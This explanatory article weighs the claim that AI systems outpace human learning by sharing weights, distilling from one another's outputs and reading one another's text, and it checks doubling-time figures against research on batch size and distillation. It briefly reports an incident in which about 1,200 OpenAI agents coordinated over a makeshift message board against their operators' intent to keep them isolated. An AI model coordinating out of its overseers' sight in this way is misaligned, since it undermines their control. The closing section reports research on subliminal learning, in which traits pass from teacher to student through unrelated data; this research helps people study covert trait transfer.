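# Can AI systems learning from one another outpace human learning? The claims and the evidence from doubling times

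## What is being claimed, and what does a doubling time measure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots acquire most of their abilities from data. Engineers build a program with many adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and let an automatic procedure tune the numbers until the program does well. People also learn from examples, and they pass on what they learn by talking, writing and demonstrating. Some researchers argue that AI systems have a large advantage in passing on what they learn, because one system can copy another, train on its answers or question it at any hour. They conclude that AI will improve far faster than people do, and supporters often cite doubling times, such as "every seven months", as evidence.

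The best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Hinton dates his change of mind to the beginning of 2023, when he came to think that neural networks on digital computers are a better form of computation than brains. He gave his reason in an October 2025 conversation with the comedian Jon Stewart, which The Singju Post transcribed: "Because they can share better."

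### How a model learns

A *model* is the program that the tuning produces, and its *weights* are the adjustable numbers inside it. Hinton usually calls them connection strengths, because they set how strongly each simulated neuron affects the others. The weights hold what the model has learned, so copying them to a second machine and running the same program there gives the same model, with the same abilities.

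A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Training* sets the model's weights, and most of it consists of predicting the next token. Suppose the text is "The kettle started to whistle". Given the first four words, the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would have made "whistle" more probable, and by how much. This list of small changes is the *gradient*. The program changes the weights a little in that direction, then repeats the process through trillions of tokens. Later stages of training pursue other goals, such as answers that human raters approve of or code that passes its tests, but they also work by changing the weights.

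Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends, so conversations with users don't change them. The model's replies depend on the frozen weights and the text in its context window.

### The claim in three steps

The argument for AI outpacing human learning has three steps:

1. AI systems can pass on what they learn faster than people can.
2. This makes the capability of AI systems grow much faster than human learning.
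3. Measured doubling times show it happening.

Each step can be true while the others are false, and different people have argued for them.

Hinton's case for fast sharing, in the November 2023 lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, is that thousands of identical digital agents can look at thousands of different datasets and combine the results "by averaging their weight changes". In June 2025, at the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he put the advantage over people at "millions of times". In January 2026, he put it at "billions of times" in a lecture at Queen's University in Canada, according to a summary on the website Stellar Moments. Both figures describe how efficiently information is shared, not how much more capable the sharing makes a model.

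Hinton has also argued that sharing leads to greater capability. His 2023 abstract gives the averaging of weight changes and the efficiency of the training procedure as reasons for his belief that digital systems "may soon be much more intelligent than us". In May 2026 he offered another argument for the same conclusion, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. He argued that a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and that the model can be trained on that contradiction. He inferred that language models "can get hugely smarter without a lot more data". His precedent was AlphaGo, which first imitated expert players of the board game Go and then far surpassed them by generating its own training data. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas a contradiction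 between two beliefs shows that there is an error but not which belief is wrong.

AI systems could share what they learn quickly and still learn slowly. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that human babies learn language faster and more efficiently than large language models do. A thousand copies of a model might pool their reading perfectly while each lesson still required far more reading than a child needs. Experiments are needed to determine whether pooling outweighs this inefficiency, because the speed of pooling alone is not enough to tell.

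The main sources for the third step are company statements and commentators, and their evidence comes from benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models on equal terms. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It put the doubling time for the length of task that AI can reliably complete at roughly four months, down from seven. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gave about three months for the period since 2024, based on time horizons measured by the evaluation group METR. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence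 Explosion* (March 2025) that the "cognitive labour" of AI models grows more than twentyfold a year. Hinton also cited the seven-month doubling on CNN in December 2025.

None of this shows that the growth comes from AI systems learning from one another. Hinton and Clark both co-authored the paper by Chan and colleagues, but its central mechanism differs from the one in Hinton's lectures. In the paper, AI systems do the work of AI researchers. They write code, run experiments and find better training methods, and the larger workforce then builds a better model. A system that halves the cost of a training run helps its successor a great deal without passing on its knowledge of chemistry or French. More chips and better ideas from human researchers also raise benchmark results. A doubling time measures the combined effect, so even an accurate one doesn't show how much AI systems learned from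 one another.

### Three channels from one system to another

One AI system can pass what it has learned to another through shared weights, outputs used as training data, or text that the second system reads while working.

The method in Hinton's lectures is weight sharing. Several identical copies of a model each process different data, and each computes its own changes to the weights. Every copy then applies the average of these changes. The copies must have the same arrangement of weights, because averaging numbers that play different roles in different networks is useless. The simplest case is copying a finished model, which transfers everything at once, though the copy can do nothing that the original could not.

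When outputs serve as training data, one model writes answers, explanations or worked solutions and another model trains on them. Only text passes between the two, so they can differ in size and design and can come from rival companies. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Synthetic data* is the wider term for training data that a model produced. In his 2023 abstract, Hinton describes a younger analog computer learning to mimic the outputs of an older one, and calls such education "a slow and painful process". A model can also learn from its own outputs. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. Some of the information then comes from outside the model, through the test suite, proof checker or other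 check on the answer.

Text read while working is the most familiar channel, because people use it all the time. One system reads another's notes, answers or criticisms in the middle of a task and changes what it does. In an Anthropic experiment in April 2026, several Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings as they went. Such exchanges can also be unplanned. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, although their operators had meant them to work in isolation.

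Sharing weights and training on outputs both change a model's weights, so the model keeps what it gains for every later task. Reading leaves the weights unchanged, and the model retains nothing from the text once it is gone. Developers can partly make up for this by saving notes to a file for the next session. They can also train a model on the notes, which can add their content to the weights.

### From a doubling time to a yearly rate

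A quantity grows *exponentially* when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Hinton likes to illustrate this with fog, as he did in Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Each hundred yards of fog removes the same fraction of the light. If that fraction is 99%, a driver can still see tail lights at one hundred yards, but at two hundred yards 99.99% of the light is gone and the car ahead is invisible. The light shrinks exponentially with distance, and exponential growth follows the same rule with a factor above one.

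The *doubling time*, T, is the time in which a steadily growing quantity doubles. If the quantity starts at Q₀, then after t months it stands at

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T).

Setting t to 12 gives the yearly growth factor, 2^(12/T), with T in months.

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | about 3.3 times | about 35 times |
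| 4.3 months | 2.8 | about 7 times | about 330 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | about 10 times | about 1,000 times |

Small differences in T make a large difference to yearly growth. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so going from 7 months to 3.6 raises growth from about 3.3 times a year to about 10. Rounding also matters, because "about four months" could mean anything between 3.5 and 4.5, which give yearly factors of 10.8 and 6.3. The four months in Anthropic's essay and the three months in the paper by Chan and colleagues correspond to growth of 8 times and 16 times a year.

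The same formula can be used to calculate a doubling time from yearly growth. If a quantity grows by a factor g in a year, its doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of g. Anthropic's essay, for example, gives task lengths of about four minutes for a Claude model of March 2024, about an hour and a half for one a year later, and 12 hours for one a year after that. The first year's growth, a factor of 22.5, implies a doubling time of 2.7 months. The second year's, a factor of 8, implies 4 months, and the two years together imply 3.2. Three models from one company are weak evidence for a trend, and researchers normally fit a line through many. Still, the example shows that changing only the start and end dates can change the estimated doubling time by more than a month.

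### Doubling of what?

A doubling time describes how fast a particular quantity grows, so "AI doubles every few months" has no meaning until somebody names the quantity. Besides the three months for task length, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for *training efficiency*, which measures how little computing is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. When training efficiency doubles, developers can train an equally good model, not one twice as good, with half the computing. The twentyfold yearly growth in "cognitive labour" converts to a doubling time of 2.8 months, but cognitive labour is the total supply of machine thinking, which can grow because more copies are running.

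Even a named quantity may need further detail. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the benchmark. That means the price halves every 3.8 months at the slow end and every 1.2 months at the fast end.

News coverage can easily confuse the length of the tasks AI can complete with the speed at which it completes them. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*, correctly reported Hinton's CNN remark that AI becomes able to complete tasks twice as long about every seven months. The article then explained this as AI doing "in minutes what used to take an hour", which describes how fast the machine works. The seven-month figure refers to tasks measured by how long they would take a person, however long the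 machine takes.

Some measures of progress cannot keep doubling. A benchmark score stops at 100%, so a model that starts at 20% can double its score only twice. Anthropic's essay reports that scores on CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce published research, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly full marks fifteen months later. Task length is an attractive measure partly because tasks can always get longer.

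Task length is measured in human working time, but it doesn't show how fast people learn. If a skilled person needs an hour for a task, the task counts as one hour long. The measurement doesn't record how many years that person took to become skilled or how quickly people are improving. A time horizon that doubles every four months is therefore evidence about the pace of AI, and comparing it with human learning requires separate evidence about the pace of human learning.

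## How do copies of one model pool what they learn?

Shared weights carry by far the most information per exchange of the three channels. Hinton's argument for digital intelligence, which starts with hardware, depends on them.

### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton set out the idea of "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm, a training method he suggested might suit brain-like hardware. Today's digital computers are "immortal" in Hinton's sense. Manufacturers make their chips so reliable that a model's weights work equally well on any of them, so what the model has learned survives the loss of any one machine.

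An analogue computer would not offer this guarantee. It would represent numbers as voltages or currents, which can save a great deal of energy, but no two devices would behave exactly alike. Training would have to fit the weights to the quirks of one device, and those weights would be of little use on any other. What the machine had learned would be lost when its hardware failed, which is why Hinton calls such knowledge mortal.

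Brains have the same limitation. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said that people cannot share what they learn by averaging because their brains are analogue and all a bit different. The strength of a connection in a teacher's brain is useful only with the neurons around it, so the teacher cannot pass it to a pupil. The teacher has to produce sentences, and the pupil's brain has to work out how to change itself so that it would say similar things.

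Identical digital copies can share what they learn without putting it into sentences, by averaging their weight changes. Hinton repeated this point in a 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, and called the averaging "very democratic". Each copy benefits from data that only one of them processed. In the 2023 abstract, Hinton gives this sharing as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

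The contrast in hardware is real, but it doesn't settle how much the copies gain from each round of averaging.

### Trillions of bits against a sentence

In the 2025 interview, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits and an exchange between copies with a trillion weights carries trillions of bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. To measure how fast speech conveys information, Christophe Coupé and colleagues recorded ten native speakers in each of 17 languages reading short texts aloud, as CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) explains. They multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable. Spanish speakers produce more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carries less information. All the languages had rates near 39 bits a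 second, so Hinton's 100-bit sentence would take about two and a half seconds to say.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, sends

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

in one full exchange. At 39 bits a second, a speaker would need 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,000 years, to say as much. If each weight counted for only one bit, as in Hinton's 2026 figure of about a trillion bits, the speech would still last some 800 years.

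Both sides of this comparison are measured in bits as the mathematician Claude Shannon defined them, which reflect how hard a message is to predict. A commenter on Language Log's *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019) pointed out that this measure has nothing to do with meaning. For example, a page of random digits scores very high even though it teaches the reader nothing.

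Learners also keep fewer bits than they receive. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about how the language works, or nearly 2,000 bits a day over 18 years. Speech carries 2,000 bits in under a minute. Children hear far more than a minute of speech a day, so only a small part of what they hear becomes knowledge of the language.

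If a thousand copies all process the same textbook, each computes the same changes to its weights and sends 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, but the average is what every copy already had. Copies that process a thousand different textbooks learn from one another, but the books share their grammar and many of their facts, so the changes overlap. Researchers have measured how quickly this overlap makes extra copies useless.

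### A thousand copies are one model with a larger batch

Developers of large language models normally use *data-parallel training*, the most common form of weight sharing. They split a *batch* of training data among many copies of the model. The copies average their gradients and all make the same change to their weights, so they are identical at the end of each round, called a *step*.

Averaging a thousand gradients, each computed from a thousand tokens, gives the gradient for all one million tokens. A thousand copies are therefore equivalent to a single model that takes batches a thousand times as large, but they finish each batch sooner. This means we can learn how much extra copies help by measuring how much larger batches help.

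*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains how much a larger batch improves each training step. Every training example pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Part of the push is common to the whole dataset, and the rest is noise specific to the example. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance of the noise by B and leaves the common part unchanged. Doubling the batch therefore makes each step almost twice as useful while noise dominates, but adds very little once the common part dominates, because two random batches then give nearly the same gradient.

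The *critical batch size*, B_crit, marks the transition. To reach a fixed level of performance, a training run needs

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

data = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit).

A training run approaches S_min, the minimum number of steps, when its batches are very large, and E_min, the minimum amount of data, when they are very small.

| Batch size | Steps needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
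| one tenth of B_crit | 11 × S_min | 1.1 × E_min |
| B_crit | 2 × S_min | 2 × E_min |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 × S_min | 11 × E_min |
| 100 × B_crit | 1.01 × S_min | 101 × E_min |

Going from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and uses 1.8 times as much data. The next tenfold increase cuts the steps by a factor of only 1.8 and uses 5.5 times as much data. The one after that cuts the steps by 8% and uses nine times as much data. Steps have to happen one after another, so S_min also sets a minimum training time that adding copies cannot reduce.

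Below the critical size, pooling works almost perfectly. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Goyal and colleagues trained an image classifier on 256 processors instead of 8, with a batch 32 times as large. Training time fell from 29 hours to one, and accuracy stayed the same.

McCandlish and colleagues also proposed estimating the critical size from the noise in the gradients, but for language models this estimate turned out to be far too low. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, took saved checkpoints of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and continued training each one with several batch sizes to see where the model's error began to rise. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, grew quickly and then levelled off at around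 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The noise-based estimate was several orders of magnitude lower. By enlarging the batch during training, Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly lower final error. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) also found that batches of ordinary size could be enlarged with little effect, with almost no difference in final error between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens.

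These measurements fit Hinton's "thousands" of copies quite well. If each copy processed one document per step, Merrill and colleagues' plateau would allow about 4,000 copies. A million copies would gain much less than their number suggests. How much less depends on where the plateau lies on the curve. McCandlish and colleagues put the critical size at the point where training needs twice the minimum data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, used a stricter threshold of 20% more data than efficient training would need. Under the first definition, a million copies would finish about twice as fast as 4,000 but use about 120 times as much text. Under the second, they would finish about six times as fast and use about 40 times as much text.

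Zhang and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical size also grows with the amount of training data, but hardly at all with the size of the model. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Power Lines*, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a formula fitted to other training runs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' fits, the critical size rises with the 0.47th power of the data, so ten times the data allows only about three times as many useful copies. The added copies can process some of the extra data, but the minimum number of steps still rises by a factor of 3.4, so training takes longer.

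### Copies that train apart and merge later

Data-parallel copies exchange information at every step, which requires very fast connections between the machines. Copies can also train separately for a while and merge afterwards. *Federated learning* applies this to devices such as phones. Each phone trains a copy on its owner's data and sends only the weight changes to a server, so the data never leave the phone. The server averages the changes and returns the result.

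DiLoCo, a method from Google researchers, does something similar for language models. Each copy takes a number of steps on its own data. The system then averages the changes in the copies' weights since the last merge and uses the result to update the shared weights. The update also carries over some of the change from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum. The designers found that this gave much better models than plain averaging of weights, the method Hinton describes in his lectures.

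*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared several ways of training a small language model and counted the traffic between machines. It measured quality by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The results below are for two copies.

| Method | Steps between merges | Perplexity | Data sent |
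|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 1 | 34.13 | 200,000 GB |
| DiLoCo | 128 | 35.35 | 94 GB |
| DiLoCo | 512 | 36.37 | 23.6 GB |
| Decoupled momentum | 128 | 35.48 | 6.7 GB |

The last method sent about 30,000 times less data than the first, and its perplexity was 4% worse. The data-parallel copies could therefore have learned almost as much without nearly all the bits they exchanged. This is a good reason not to treat the trillions of bits in Hinton's comparison as a measure of knowledge.

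With four copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than data-parallel training when it merged them every 128 steps, so small differences in the table may be due to chance or tuning. But merging every 512 steps instead of every 128 gave a worse model in all four comparisons, two with the language model and two with an image classifier.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google have since tested the approach on larger models in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They trained eight copies that never waited for one another, dividing the weights into 24 fragments and merging each fragment once every 24 steps. At 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, the results matched those of data-parallel training. After a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 with data-parallel training. With the decoupled method, a broken chip stops one copy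 instead of all of them. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a related method for models with more than 100 billion weights.

In the Google experiments, scores were lower when merges included too few copies. On a mixture of faster and slower chips, the system often merged as soon as one copy was ready, so most merges included only that copy. Its average scores were 51.4 on text and 25.7 on images, compared with 54.4 and 37.6 for a system that waited for all eight copies. Adding a short wait so that more copies could join each merge raised its scores to about the same level.

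The copies' weights have to stay close together for averaging to work, because matching weights in two networks with the same structure can play different roles. For example, two networks that start from different random weights might both learn to recognise cats and dogs. In one, the first neuron responds to cats and the second to dogs, and in the other it is the reverse. Each network works, but averaging their weights gives two neurons that respond weakly to both animals. Copies with a common starting point avoid this at first, because their neurons have the same roles. As they train separately on different data, changes that help one copy begin to interfere with what another has learned.

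Developers sometimes merge specialised models trained from the same base model, and this can work when the additional training was short. But the DiLoCo results cover copies that trained separately for tens or hundreds of steps at a time. They don't support the idea that two copies could spend a year training separately, one in chemistry and the other in law, and then have their weights averaged to produce an expert in both.

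### Does each copy learn enough?

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, has objected that parallel copies help only if each one learns enough from each interaction. An equation from Li and colleagues is useful here:

learning per second = learning per sample × samples per second.

Extra copies raise the second factor, but Huszár's objection is about the first. Extra copies do not raise the first factor, and they reduce it once the batch exceeds its critical size.

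Pooling can still work when the first factor, how much each interaction teaches, is small. OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 learned from the results of their own play, a method called *reinforcement learning*. A single moment of such a game gives very little information about which moves were good, yet McCandlish and colleagues found that these agents could use batches of millions of moments. The critical batch size is roughly the ratio of noise to signal, so when each interaction teaches less, more copies can take part before they begin to repeat one another, though learning this way takes a huge amount of play.

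Li and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested reinforcement learning on a language model with 30 billion weights. The model wrote eight answers to each of many mathematics problems, and an automatic check marked them. With batches of 64 to 1,024 problems per step, the model learned about the same amount from each answer. With 2,048 or more, it learned less from each. More than 8,000 answers could therefore contribute fully to one update, provided that the researchers also increased the size of the update. When they doubled the batch without increasing the update size, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score.

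Huszár's objection is strongest when the model learns nothing from an interaction. The training method in this experiment compares the eight answers to a problem and makes the better ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the others, so the problem contributes no gradient. Li and colleagues removed problems that the model always or never solved. A thousand copies that all fail have nothing to pool. But if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a thousand parallel attempts will produce one success on average, and every copy can then learn from it.

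Extra copies can speed up a model's training, but they don't reduce the total experience it needs. Douillard and colleagues trained a model on a fixed 128 billion tokens and let the number of copies rise from 4 to as many as 16 for parts of the run. Training took 38% less time, and the benchmark scores barely changed.

Huszár's condition therefore matters most where experience is slow or expensive to gather. Text is plentiful and a computer can mark millions of mathematics answers, so developers can supply enough examples even if a model needs far more of them than a person does. Clinical trials and year-long business projects provide far fewer examples, so a model that learns little from each one will remain limited however many copies are running.

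### Do models in use pool their experience?

Deployed models in 2026 generally have frozen weights, so thousands of copies of a chatbot don't talk to different people all day and average what they have learned at night, as Hinton's description might suggest. The software company Workday, reporting on a summit held that year, described frozen weights as a constraint of standard digital systems. They also make the service cheaper, because one set of weights can handle many users' conversations at once.

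A thousand copies working in a thousand offices therefore end the day with the same weights they had in the morning. A later model can learn from their experience if the developer collects the conversations, selects useful ones and trains on them. The averaging that Hinton describes then happens during that training run, among copies processing data that the developer has chosen.

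## How does one model learn from another's answers?

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Unlike averaging, it doesn't require the models to have matching weights. The student can learn to copy the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, train on text the teacher has written, or write its own text for the teacher to grade.

### A probability for every word

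Suppose a language model has only three words to choose from to continue the sentence "She poured herself a cup of". A well-trained teacher model gives "tea" a probability of 90%, "coffee" 9.9% and "gravel" 0.1%. A student model trained only on the answer "tea" gets no information that "coffee" would also have been sensible and "gravel" absurd.

The gradient shows the difference. A model computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes each score in proportion to the gap between the target probability and the student's own. If the student starts with a probability of one third for each word, the pushes are:

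| Word | Teacher's probability | Push from the answer "tea" | Push from the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 90% | +0.67 | +0.57 |
| coffee | 9.9% | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| gravel | 0.1% | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Training on the single answer lowers the student's probabilities for "coffee" and "gravel" equally, while training on the teacher's probabilities lowers "gravel" more. A student could learn the same thing from many sampled answers, but "gravel" would appear only about once in a thousand. Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so the teacher's probabilities provide tens of thousands of numbers at each position, compared with one token from written text.

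*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) sets out the standard method, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. One difficulty is that a confident teacher model gives wrong answers tiny probabilities. A teacher that recognises handwritten digits might give one picture of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and the reverse for another 2. Those probabilities show which 2s look like 3s, but they are too small to have much effect on the student's training.

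Hinton and his co-authors therefore flatten the probabilities with a *temperature*, τ. If zᵢ is the score of answer i, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

At τ = 1 this gives the model's ordinary probabilities. At τ = 2, the teacher's 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% become 73.3%, 24.3% and 2.4%, so the student gets a much clearer signal about coffee and gravel. The student then trains to reduce the loss

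loss = −τ² × Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ × log q_correct.

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the raised temperature. The last term uses the ordinary temperature and rewards the student for giving the correct answer a high probability, when that answer is known. The number λ sets the weight of that term, and a low weight usually worked best. The factor τ² keeps the two terms in balance, because the raised temperature shrinks the first term's gradient by about that factor.

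On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training pictures. This left its overall score for the answer "3" much too low, but once they raised that score, the network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

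In a speech recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks from different random weights. Averaging the networks' weights would be useless, but averaging their predictions raised the share of short slices of sound classified correctly from 58.9% for a single network to 61.1%. A single student network trained on the averaged predictions reached 60.8%. Distillation can thus pool what separate networks have learned even when their weights don't match.

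### Text the teacher writes

Users of a commercial chatbot normally see its text but not its probabilities, so a company that wants to learn from a rival's model has to train on that text. This loses less information than the three-word example might suggest. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an American AI company, explains that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so a student with enough text is still learning to match those probabilities. When the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student also trains on every intermediate step.

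The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. After training on 800,000 examples from R1, two older Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. A newer model with 8 billion weights scored 60% after Thinking Machines Lab trained it on 400,000 problems and solutions from another reasoning model. Each further gain took more examples, and the company estimated by extrapolation that a score of 70% would take about 2 million, five times as many as it had used.

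A student model trained on a teacher's answers sees only situations that the teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no examples of how to recover, and its errors can build up over a long answer. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions where beginners get stuck. It also cites a 2023 finding that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

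### The teacher as grader

*On-policy distillation* addresses the first weakness by starting from the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for each token as

reward = log p(token) − log q(token),

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is log 0.1, or −2.3. If the teacher would have given it 80%, the reward is +0.47. Averaged over everything the student might write, the reward is the negative of a quantity called the *reverse KL divergence*,

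KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

which is zero when student and teacher agree. Raising the reward therefore brings the student closer to the teacher in the situations that the student actually reaches.

Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it normally scores each answer as a whole, while on-policy distillation scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student did the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. Scoring with the teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases where the reasoning first went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

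The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba compared the two methods, starting both from a student that had already trained on a teacher's text. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the results, which include scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
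| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results on both tests in a tenth of the computing time. In Thinking Machines Lab's own experiment, it raised the 8-billion-weight student from 60% to 70% on AIME'24 using about 77,000 problems. That took 9 to 30 times less computing than the company's estimate for reaching 70% by training on more of the teacher's text. The 30 includes the computing the teacher would need to write that text.

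These comparisons assume that a teacher model already exists. Distillation makes an ability cheap to copy, but someone must first pay to train a model that has it, and a company that already has the strongest model in the world has no stronger one to learn from.

The student also needs some training in a subject before a teacher's grades can help. The teacher can grade only what the student writes, and a student that hasn't been trained on a company's internal documents will never write the relevant facts. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trains students on text before having the teacher grade their attempts.

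A model can learn without a stronger teacher by acting as its own, with an advantage in that role such as seeing a worked solution to the problem. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* on five Qwen3 and OLMo models that reason at length before answering. The training made the models worse at long chains of reasoning.

Several teachers can also teach one student. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a specialist teacher for each subject grades the student's attempts at questions in that subject. A chemistry model and a law model can still grade the same student even if their weights have drifted too far apart to average.

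### When a better teacher stops helping

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts a student's error from the teacher's error, the student's size and the amount of text the student trains on. If the student's size and data grow without limit, its error approaches the teacher's. For a student of fixed size, improving the teacher helps up to a point and then makes the student worse, an effect known as the *capacity gap*.

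The turning point depends on the ratio of the teacher's error to the error the student would reach if trained on its data without a teacher. A larger student with more data can therefore make use of a better teacher. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that developers could calculate the best teacher size from the student's size alone, using small experiments to predict the result for large models.

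Hinton's digit experiments gave an early hint of the problem. Students with at least 300 units in each layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but students with only 30 did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, which give less weight to the teacher's least likely answers. A very small network apparently learns better from only part of the information in the teacher's answers.

The capacity gap is a bigger obstacle for a model that has to run on a phone than for a rival company's flagship model, which can be as large as its teacher.

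### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also pick up traits that their training text never mentions. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model to love owls, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining answers often names the owl as its favourite animal, although it never saw the instruction.

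*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the weights the two models had in common. If teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher on any data, even numbers, tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, so the student also becomes more like the teacher on other subjects. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

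Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on. The effect also depended on context. When training and testing used the same system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation), one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals. When the researchers left the system prompt out of the test, it did so in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for an untrained model.

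Feng and colleagues repeated the LoRA experiments, tuning the learning rate separately for each add-on size, and found that smaller add-ons transferred the trait more strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights also transferred the trait when students had far more data. Tang and colleagues observed transfer without LoRA as well, so the effect isn't limited to that method.

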